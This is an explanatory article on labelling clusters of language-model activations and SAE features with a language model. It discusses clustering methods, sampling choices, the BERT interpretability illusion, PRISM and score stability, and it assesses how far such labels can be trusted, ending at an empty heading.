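# Using a language model to name clusters of neural activations: how far the labels can be trusted

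## What a cluster of activations is and what its label claims

Cluster labelling is a method in interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally. A researcher collects activations, the lists of numbers that a network produces while it processes text, and groups those that lie close together into clusters. The researcher then asks a language model, called the labeller, for a short name, or label, for each cluster, such as "names of ice-hockey teams". Researchers use almost the same method to label single neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, and much of the evidence on whether such labels are right comes from that work.

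### From text to activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector that a layer produces for a token is the token's activation at that layer. The number "9.6" has different activations in "9.6 percent" and "9.6 billion euros" because its neighbours differ.

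To collect activations, a researcher runs a trained network on text and saves these vectors. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did this for BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, using 250,000 news sentences (about 5 million tokens). When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors to get one activation per word. To keep the computation feasible, they dropped function words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. About 210,000 activations remained for each layer.

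### How an algorithm groups them

Dalvi and colleagues used hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion. Every activation starts as a cluster of its own. For each pair of clusters the algorithm works out how much the spread inside clusters would grow if the two became one, and it merges the pair with the smallest growth. It repeats this until K clusters remain, where K is a number that the researcher chose beforehand. "Spread" here means the sum of squared distances between the members of a cluster and their mean. For clusters A and B, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, a merger adds

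$$\frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

so small clusters with nearby means merge early. The order of the mergers also forms a tree, in which two clusters that would merge next are siblings. Dalvi and colleagues set K to 1,000, which works out at some 210 words per cluster on average.

K-means, the main alternative, starts from K provisional centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) used K-means to group activations from models trained on program code.

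The choice between Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering, and k-means depends largely on memory and time. Ward's method compares all pairs of activations, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens, and larger runs failed. K-means clustered 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes with under 18 gigabytes. When Yu and colleagues ranked the methods, k-means came out ahead of hierarchical clustering in some combinations of model and dataset and behind it in others, although people often say that hierarchical clustering produces more coherent groups.

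Both algorithms put every activation into exactly one cluster, and both return K clusters even if the activations have no natural groups. A language model could still name those clusters.

### Clusters, neurons and SAE features

Feldhus and Kopf define a neuron as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward part. It has one number for each token, and researchers count it as active when that number is positive. Most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to sum up in a phrase.

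Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find cleaner units. An SAE is a separate network trained on the activations of the network being studied. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list, $f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec}$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero entries in $f(x)$, so nearly all entries are zero for any one token. Each entry is an SAE feature. The SAEs labelled in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had as many as 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

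Findings about labels for neurons or SAE features apply only partly to clusters, even though the labeller reads some text and returns a phrase in all three cases. Neurons and features are active to varying degrees, so a researcher can rank the examples by strength and show the labeller the strongest. Some known faults in labels come from this selection. Cluster members have no such ranking unless a researcher adds one, such as distance from the mean.

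Another difference is that a neuron or SAE feature has a value for any token run through the network, while a cluster made by Ward's method is only a list of the tokens that went into it. Researchers need a separate rule to assign new tokens to clusters. Dalvi and colleagues first tried assigning each new word to the nearest cluster mean, which worked badly because the clusters had irregular shapes. They then trained a classifier on the clusters. It reached 75% precision on held-out examples, and they raised this further by accepting only assignments with a confidence above 0.97. So when a cluster's label fails on new text, the assignment rule may be the cause.

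A token belongs to only one cluster but can activate dozens of SAE features, so a cluster often mixes properties that an SAE would ideally separate. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of a cluster of German football players' first names that all appear at the start of a sentence. Their scheme would tag this cluster for origin, sport, type of name and position in the sentence. A short label that mentions only football would leave out the other three properties.

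Finally, each SAE feature comes with a direction, its column of $W_{dec}$, which a researcher can add to an activation or subtract from it to see what happens. For a cluster, the researcher has to construct a direction first, which Yu and colleagues do by averaging the cluster's members.

### From hand labels to automatic ones

People first named BERT's clusters by reading them. Dalvi and colleagues randomly drew 279 of the final layer's 1,000 clusters and showed each to three annotators as a word cloud, with the sentences the words came from. The annotators judged whether the cluster was meaningful, named it if it was, and judged whether it could merge with its sibling into a larger meaningful group. The annotators found 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful and 36 not, and ended up with 174 distinct labels. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform behind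 this work, on which six linguists labelled the BERT clusters and could look up unfamiliar words on the web.

Annotators' agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful was 0.61 in Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Raw agreement was 92%, but the annotators said yes to most clusters, so raters answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed almost 80% of the time. The kappa of 0.61 is probably an overestimate, because it compares each annotator with a consolidated verdict that drew on the annotators' own answers. It also covers only whether a cluster has a meaning at all, which is easier to judge than whether "feminine roles" or "domestic work" is the right name for it.

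Standard linguistic tags could not replace the annotators. Dalvi and colleagues checked all 1,000 clusters against these tags and counted a match when 90% of a cluster's words shared a tag. Part-of-speech tags matched the most clusters, at 30%. Many of the distinctions the annotators saw, such as the one between land, sea and flying animals, have no standard tag.

Automated labeling began with neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Other researchers still applied the procedure to SAE features, and some soon used ChatGPT to name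 BERT clusters.

Language models write the labels because SAEs have too many features for any team of linguists to read through. A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and the largest have many millions. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs of both those typical sizes for three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models. That is more than 800,000 features per layer at a single sparsity setting. On Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, the developers recommend the 64k and 256k sizes for general use. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features with an open-weight model at $200.

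Many of the labels go into catalogues that people browse and search. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT5-mini label 36,864 features of an SAE for the small model SmolLM2, converted each label into a vector, and laid the labels out on a map. The groups on such a map are groups of labels, and the activations behind them may not lie close together. Willison (2023) quoted a passage on his blog in which Bills and colleagues described a similar process of clustering GPT-4's neuron explanations and having GPT-4 name the clusters. A mistake in the first round of naming carries over into the second.

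Researchers also use labels to explain single decisions. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) explains a classifier's decision by identifying the cluster that the relevant activation falls into. Other researchers want to steer a model by strengthening a feature whose label sounds right, or to audit the model for bias. In 2023, OpenAI hoped the method would eventually help detect safety problems before a model's release.

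### Three things a label can claim

These uses depend on different claims about the cluster. A researcher who labels a cluster "decimal numbers" may mean only that the phrase fits the examples on the screen, which is the descriptive claim. The predictive claim is that the phrase also fits members nobody has looked at yet and doesn't fit what lies outside the cluster. The causal claim is that the phrase names something the network itself represents and uses. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and establishing one gives fairly little support to the others.

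To check the descriptive claim, someone only has to read the label alongside the examples. This check is quick, but it is also the most open to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or reading evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis already held, because the examples that suggested the label are also used to confirm it. A label can even fit its examples for reasons unrelated to the network. Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the active word in each passage with double angle brackets, and one of the resulting labels describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". That label accurately describes the labeller's prompt, but the brackets had nothing to do with SmolLM2.

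Testing the predictive claim requires held-out examples, which the labeller did not see, and these must include non-members as well as members. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives a strict version of the claim for neurons, under which a neuron must activate on "all and only" the texts that fit the explanation. The "only" matters because a label can fit every member of a cluster and still fit non-members. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found two sibling clusters of decimal numbers in BERT, one of percentages and one of sums of money. The label "decimal numbers" fits every member of both clusters, so it does not distinguish them. The sums of money are hard negatives for the percentage cluster, meaning non-members that resemble its members, and the label would look perfect if the test left them out.

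Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate passages where a feature is active from passages where it is inactive. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this because, with 1,000 clusters of equal size, a rule that rejected every word would be right 99.9% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of members accepted and the share of non-members rejected, so it gives that rule 0.5, the same as guessing.

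Even if a label predicts activations well, its causal claim may be false. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The label "full stops" would predict its activity very well, but the neuron might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. The network might also carry information that its later layers ignore. To test a causal claim, a researcher has to change the activation inside the network and watch what happens to the output. If removing a cluster's average direction changes the model's verdicts, the direction affects the model's output, but the label may still be the wrong name for it.

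A feature can have an easily described effect on a model's output even when no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues describe one such SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words to do with reputation when it is active. A label for this feature scored only 0.6 when judged by how well it picked out the texts that activate the feature. Anyone who kept only labels with high predictive scores would probably discard this label, and the feature with it.

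Claims about bias tend to go from describing a cluster to asserting that it affects what the model does. One of the BERT clusters put "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included the word "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff, though nothing in the headline indicated anyone's sex. Dalvi and colleagues argued that relying on such groupings in predictions raises concerns about fairness. The concern is reasonable, and the cluster is good evidence that BERT places these words near one another. But the clustering did not test whether that closeness has a causal effect on BERT's predictions.

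## How the grouping and the choice of examples limit the label

A labeller's only information about a cluster is what a researcher puts in its prompt. Before writing that prompt, the researcher has chosen a corpus, a layer of the network, a number of clusters and a rule for picking examples from each cluster. Different choices could have produced a different label for the same part of the network, even if the labeller made no mistakes.

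### The number of clusters and the layer

There are two standard ways to choose K, the number of clusters. The elbow method plots the total spread inside clusters against K and picks the K at the bend, after which extra clusters reduce the spread only slightly. The silhouette method compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and picks the K that separates the clusters most clearly. Dalvi and colleagues tried both on BERT's activations, and neither gave reliable results. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) reports the same for seven BERT-like models. This may mean that the activations have no natural number of groups, although both methods can also fail when groups have irregular shapes.

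Both studies set the number of clusters, K, to 1,000 by trial and error. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. These limits are sensible for people who have to read the clusters, but they have little to do with how BERT organises words.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* reports consistent results for other values of K and for a different split of the same news corpus. These results are overall percentages, such as the 47.2% of clusters in one version of BERT that matched a standard linguistic category. But an overall percentage can stay the same while individual clusters merge or divide and their labels change.

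With Ward's method, lowering K by one merges two sibling clusters and leaves all the others unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators judged 187 clusters together with their siblings and found that 142 of the pairs (75.9%) formed a meaningful larger group. American rock bands and British rock bands, for example, would become "rock bands". Both the narrow and the broad label are correct, and which one a reader gets depends on K. In the other 45 cases the annotators did not confirm a meaningful group, but a labeller would probably still return a phrase for the mixture.

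K-means has no such tree, so changing K can move every boundary, as can changing the random start. Yu and colleagues ran k-means from three random starts and found that the average effect of removing a cluster's direction from the network barely changed, but this doesn't show that the three runs produced the same clusters.

The kind of cluster also depends on the layer. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts* found many clusters in the lower layers whose words merely share a string of letters, partly because these models split words into pieces. Clusters that match grammatical categories were more common in higher layers. Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of sentence-opening words mainly in BERT's last layers. Their annotators labelled only clusters from the final layer, so the hand-made labels don't describe how BERT groups words in earlier layers.

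### Frequent words, lifted words and sentences

The simplest summary of a cluster is a list of its most frequent words. Dalvi and colleagues' word clouds are a version of this, with each word sized by its frequency in the cluster. Such a list hides rare members and can also hide what sets the cluster apart, since a word may top the list only because it is common everywhere.

Ranking words by lift corrects for this. The lift of a word $w$ in a cluster $c$ is

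$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}=\frac{P(c\mid w)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(w\mid c)$ is the word's share of the tokens in the cluster and $P(w)$ is its share of all the tokens that went into the clustering. A lift of 1 means that the word is no more common in the cluster than elsewhere. The second form, which follows from Bayes' rule, shows the weakness of the measure. Any word whose occurrences all fall in the cluster gets the highest possible lift, $1/P(c)$, even if it occurs only once. In a cluster with a thousandth of all tokens, a word seen once scores 1,000, while a word with eight of its ten occurrences in the cluster scores 800. Without a minimum count, rare words and typing errors can crowd out the typical members.

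The earlier selection of words affects both rankings. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts* kept 25,000 different words with ten occurrences each, so $P(w)$ is the same for every word, and lift and frequency rank the words in the same order. Dalvi and colleagues' cut-off of ten occurrences excluded the most common words in their news corpus from every cluster and label.

A bare word list also omits context, without which BERT's clusters of percentages and of money amounts look much alike. Showing the sentences matters even more when a network groups words by the text they come from. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, 78% of BERT's last-layer clusters on a sentiment task consisted of either positive or negative sentences, which a list of the words might not reveal. But sentences contain much besides the word in question, so a labeller may name their shared topic instead of the property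 that holds the cluster together. They also have to be short enough to fit the prompt. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens and expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text.

### Strongest examples or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues compared two ways of picking passages for the labeller on more than 500 SAE features. One took the passages with the strongest activations, and the other sampled from the whole activation range. They scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not. They used two scoring methods, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a scorer uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

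Labels written from only the strongest examples scored lower on average than labels written from examples across the whole range of activation. They produced fewer false positives on passages where the feature was inactive, but more misses on passages where it was weakly active. For one feature, the labeller was shown only the strongest examples and wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. Adding these to the label raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93 and fuzzing accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95.

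For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, little better than guessing. A wider sample can therefore make a clear pattern harder to find by including weak activations.

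The average result also depends on how Paulo and colleagues built the test. They weighted every tenth of the activation range equally, which favours labels that cover the whole range. They point out that testing only on passages with the strongest activations would not have revealed that the other labels were narrow. A researcher who cares only about strong activations might still prefer the narrow label.

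A researcher who ranks a cluster's members by their distance from the mean faces a similar choice about which ones to show the language model. The members nearest the mean tend to look alike, and a label based on them may not fit those at the edges. BERT's clusters have irregular shapes, so their means may not lie among typical members. A random sample is safer if it is large enough to include the smaller groups inside the cluster.

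### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Sampling the whole activation range doesn't help if the corpus is narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a single unit can seem to represent quite different concepts in different corpora. They used 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they saved the final-layer vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of every input, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 positions a neuron, which is not how Feldhus and Kopf use the word. They ranked each corpus's sentences by their value at a given position and read the top ten.

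In the Quora corpus, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they began with dates and reported events, such as a wartime pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A labeller given only the Quora sentences could reasonably have labelled the neuron "questions about song meanings", and testing that label on more Quora questions would probably have supported it.

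To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in BERT's activation space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the researchers had picked them. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random sets (14%). The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. That average may rest on few neurons, because the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that the study used 25 sets of sentences in total rather than testing 25 neurons on every corpus.

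The result for random directions is more damaging, because their top sentences shared a pattern as often as a neuron's did, even though nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each corpus. A linear classifier could distinguish most of the corpora using only the activation vectors.

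The second cause is that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space. The sentences at the far end of a direction are often near neighbours, which share a topic or form regardless of what the direction represents. To test this, the researchers measured the overlap between the distances among a direction's top sentences and the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. Both values are small, but the difference was statistically significant. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. In the Quora corpus, the most outlying 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed them.

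The third cause is the annotators, some of whom found patterns far more readily than others. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions. The annotators were human, so the illusion can arise even when a language model doesn't write the labels.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened in 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is still well above chance for four corpora at once, but most of the trends in one corpus did not carry over to the rest.

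Clusters avoid part of this problem because a cluster's label describes only one neighbourhood, while a neuron's label suggests that a concept becomes more prominent all the way along a direction. But if neighbours in BERT's space are usually similar, almost any neighbourhood will have a pattern that someone can describe, so a sensible label isn't evidence that the algorithm found a real group. No one has shown that the BERT clusters would look the same outside the news, either. Dalvi and colleagues used only news text, and the second sample in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts* came from the same news dataset.

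### PRISM: several labels for one unit

If a neuron responds to several kinds of text, one remedy is to give it several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this by clustering the texts that activate it most:

1. They run 512-token excerpts from C4, a large web corpus, through the network and average the neuron's or SAE feature's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% they take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the percentiles, which gives a wider mix than the 1,000 strongest would.
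2. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. For each cluster, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations, in which brackets mark the most active tokens, and summarises what they have in common.

PRISM clusters texts by the similarity of their embeddings from a separate model, so the clusters don't show that the studied network separates the texts in the same way.

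Kopf and colleagues tested each label by having a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then calculated AUROC, the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than a random control text. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The table compares PRISM with the highest-scoring rival method for each kind of unit.

| Units labelled | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, mean of five labels | Best rival method |
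|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best-of-five figures, which overstate PRISM's performance because the best of five attempts tends to beat a single attempt even when all are equally poor. With ten target texts and 1,000 controls, the best of five meaningless labels would average about 0.61, by a rough calculation that treats the texts and labels as independent. The result for GPT-2 XL neurons is far above that and the result for Llama neurons is also higher, but the results for SAE features are not. Averaging over 512 tokens may be part of the reason, since an SAE feature that is active on only a few tokens will have a low average.

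The mean has the opposite bias, because it can be low even when every label is correct. If a neuron responds strongly to one kind of text and weakly to four others, one high-scoring label and four low-scoring ones may describe it correctly. Kopf and colleagues also varied the number of clusters and found that more clusters raised the best score and lowered the average. They attribute this to some clusters capturing finer patterns and others splitting coherent ones, though having more labels to choose from would also raise the best score.

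PRISM always makes five clusters, so a unit with one meaning gets five similar labels, and a unit with eight meanings loses some of them. To tell these cases apart, Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the five labels are. The labels for one Gemma Scope feature were all about time, while those for one GPT-2 XL neuron were much more varied. Seven people who rated the labels of eight units broadly agreed with these similarity scores. The variety may partly reflect the C4 corpus, because Kopf and colleagues didn't check whether other corpora gave the same five patterns.

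### How corpora and random draws move the scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far the choice of corpus and examples affects the scores of SAE feature labels. They aimed for about 250 active features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the labeller and the wording of the label, one at a time. To see whether a feature kept its score, they used the intraclass correlation:

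$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across repetitions. An ICC near 1 means scores mostly reflect lasting differences between features. The researchers count anything below 0.5 as poor.

Detection was the most stable of the four scoring methods overall. Its ICC was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus when the labels were reworded, and 0.75 and 0.85 when a different model wrote them. It was only 0.15 and 0.41 when the corpus changed, and 0.18 and 0.07 when new examples were drawn from the same corpus. In this experiment, a feature's score depended far more on which examples were drawn than on which model wrote the label.

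This instability is not visible in the average scores. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Choosing the features with the best-scoring labels for further study may therefore be largely a matter of luck.

A low ICC between corpora may reflect real differences between the texts. For example, a feature that responds to program code may correctly score well on GitHub and poorly on Wikipedia. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. On one scoring method, the top ten features from these two corpora overlapped less than chance would predict. ICC also falls when features differ little in quality, which may partly explain the low values.

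The labels stayed similar across conditions on two automatic measures of text similarity, which suggests that much of the instability came from the passages used for scoring. The result also seems to differ from the BERT illusion, where a new corpus led to a new interpretation. However, two labels can score as similar on automatic measures and still pick out different texts. The experiment covered one layer per model and used a single scorer, so the figures may differ for other layers or scorers.

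The corpus also determines which features can get a label. In Pythia, 258 features had at least one activating example in the Pile, and 215 had one in Wikipedia. Requiring exactly ten examples cut the number of usable Apertus features by 51%. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features of one large SAE never activated in a 10-million-token sample, but this fell to 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data.

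Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. A researcher can adapt this to clusters by drawing two separate samples of a cluster's members, getting a label from each, and checking whether each label fits the other sample.

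## How a language model turns examples into a name

After choosing the examples, a researcher puts them into a prompt and asks the labeller for a name. The labeller has no other information, so it bases the name on what the words usually have in common. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT as the labeller and had people rate the results. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so its error rates no longer apply to current models, but its mistakes are still instructive because later labellers work from similar prompts.

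### Word lists and a one-line instruction

Mousi and colleagues used news sentences, as Dalvi and colleagues had, but collected activations from five models, including BERT. From each layer they took ten occurrences of each of 25,000 words and used Ward's method to group these 250,000 activations into 600 clusters, an average of about 417 per cluster. Their employer, the Qatar Computing Research Institute, released about 39,000 labelled clusters as the *Transformers Concept Net*. At 600 clusters per layer, that is 13 layers for each 12-layer model, so the release probably includes clusters of the input vectors too.

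Mousi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the list of words in each cluster and asked for "a short and concise label" that best described them. They left out the sentences the words came from to keep the prompts cheap. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, so the same list should nearly always produce the same label. Repeating a word as often as it occurred in the cluster gave more meaningful labels than listing each word once.

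An earlier prompt had produced illustrations along with the labels, so the researchers told ChatGPT to return "only the labels and nothing else". This made the output easy to collect, but the instruction didn't specify what ChatGPT should return when the words had nothing in common.

### What the raters accepted

For the ratings, Mousi and colleagues used clusters from BERT's last layer that Dalvi and colleagues' annotators had already labelled. Three raters judged ChatGPT's labels for 269 of these clusters, using a word cloud and sample sentences. The table gives the majority verdicts and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters beyond chance.

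| Question | Majority verdict | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT's label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| Is the acceptable label accurate? | 181 accurate, 60 imprecise | 0.34 |
| Which label is better, ChatGPT's or the human one? | 82 ChatGPT, 121 equal, 58 human, 8 no majority | 0.56 |

The raters thus accepted 90.7% of the labels and called about three quarters of the accepted ones accurate. As a share of all 269 clusters, the accurate labels come to 67%. That figure is soft, because the raters agreed only weakly on what counts as accurate. (The table in the preprint gives a kappa of 0.34 for this question, while its running text has 0.31.)

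Mousi and colleagues emphasise that ChatGPT's labels were as good as the human ones or better in 75.5% of cases, but by the same count the human labels were as good or better in 67%. Raters could also easily have worked out which labels were ChatGPT's, because the human labels were codes made up of a type and subtypes, such as semantic, entertainment, sport and ice hockey, while ChatGPT wrote phrases such as "Terms related to ice hockey". Raters may have preferred a readable phrase to a code.

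The ratings are only indirect evidence about the 39,000 released labels. They cover one layer of one model, and they use Dalvi and colleagues' division of that layer into 1,000 clusters instead of the new division into 600. The lower layers are probably harder for ChatGPT, because many of their clusters are based on spelling and ChatGPT was bad at noticing shared letters.

### The pull towards meaning

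Mousi and colleagues sorted both sets of labels by type. Semantic labels describe a shared meaning, and lexical labels describe a shared written form, such as a hyphen or a capital letter. Morphological labels describe a part of speech, and syntactic labels describe a position in the sentence.

| Type of label | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Lexical | 1.1% | 16.7% |
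| Morphological | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Syntactic | no figure | 2.2% |
| Uninterpretable | 3.3% | 9.7% |

ChatGPT's labels described meaning and almost never mentioned form. Its column adds up to only 92.9%, but the missing 7.1% is too small to change this pattern.

One cluster consisted of verbs in the third person singular of the present tense, the form in "she runs". ChatGPT named it "Actions/Events in News Articles". This label leaves out the grammatical form, which the human annotators had noticed and which sets these verbs apart from others. The label is loosely true, but "actions" would describe many past-tense verbs just as well, and every cluster in the study came from news articles. ChatGPT had seen no articles, so it presumably guessed the source from the vocabulary.

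The instructions may explain part of the difference between ChatGPT and people. The human annotators used a scheme that listed lexical and syntactic types as well as semantic ones. To make their work easier, Alam and colleagues' platform also automatically tagged clusters with any linguistic categories that applied. ChatGPT had only the request for a short label.

Labelling clusters by meaning isn't always a mistake. People gave a lexical label to about 45 of the 269 clusters and ChatGPT to about three, yet Mousi and colleagues attributed only eight of the 58 cases where the human label was judged better to a missed linguistic relation. The clusters that people labelled "hyphenated" suggest why. Of the nine that the paper lists, ChatGPT described four as types of sports scores, and others as awards, family relationships or American party affiliations. A score such as 6-4 is both hyphenated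 and a tennis score. "Hyphenated" fits all nine clusters but doesn't distinguish them, so "Tennis Scores" is arguably the more useful name. Neither label shows which property led BERT to group the words.

ChatGPT's labels are harder to defend for five clusters that people had recognised as words at the start of a sentence. It called one "Sports Terminology" and another "Numerical data". ChatGPT received the words without their sentences, so it had little evidence of what they shared beyond their capital letters.

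### What a different prompt changes

Mousi and colleagues fixed every labelling error among the lexical clusters by asking a narrower question. They told ChatGPT to name the string of letters that the words had in common, or to reply "NA" if there was none. For example, a cluster that had been labelled "Superlative and ordinal adjectives" got a label about hyphens and the ending "-based".

The researchers knew which clusters needed the narrower prompt because people had already labelled them, but the other tens of thousands of clusters have no human labels. A researcher could run every prompt on every cluster, but would then need a separate test to choose between a label about letters and a label about meaning.

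A prompt that asked for a part of speech had mixed results. ChatGPT had first named one cluster "Surnames with 'Mc' prefix", although some of the names didn't begin with "Mc". With the new prompt, it answered "proper nouns", which fits every member but is much less specific. Mousi and colleagues thought "Irish names" would also have been right. The original label seems to have described the most conspicuous members and ignored the others.

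They also asked for three keywords instead of a label, hoping for answers closer to the layered human codes. ChatGPT often just listed members of the cluster, such as the names of three players for a cluster of baseball players.

### Cricket scores without the cricket

Another cluster contained numbers from cricket reports, including one that said Gloucestershire finished on 315 for seven. ChatGPT labelled the cluster "Numerical Data" when given only the numbers, and "Cricket Scores" after Mousi and colleagues added ten sentences from the reports to the prompt. It had also given labels about numerical values to clusters of percentages, sums of money and baseball scores, and it labelled each correctly once the prompt included sentences.

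Adding sentences didn't improve the label in most cases. Of the 58 clusters for which raters preferred the human label, ten had triggered a content filter and eight involved a linguistic relation. The label improved for 11 of the remaining 40, though the paper's appendix gives the figure as 9 of 38. For a cluster that people had named "Rock bands and artists in the US", ChatGPT's label stayed imprecise even with the sentences.

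The language model can also give several clusters the same vague label. Mousi and colleagues labelled clusters from the last layer of a BERT model that had been trained further to recognise parts of speech. Of the 17 number clusters, 14 got a label that amounts to "numbers", and 10 of the 13 noun clusters got the label "Nouns". Each of these labels may be correct, but a reader can't use them to tell the clusters apart.

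*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) points out that labelling clusters one at a time has no built-in check against duplicate labels, or against labels too vague to identify their cluster. The paper is about clusters of documents, but the same applies to clusters of activations. Later projects have added fixes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of over 33,000 concepts, made by clustering nearly 14 million short tags, in which the researchers linked near-duplicates. For *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), researchers labelled neurons in a system that recommends products, and the labeller added a subtype whenever a broad label resembled an earlier one. This removes the duplicate, but the added detail may not be true of the neuron.

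### The 26 clusters that people could not name

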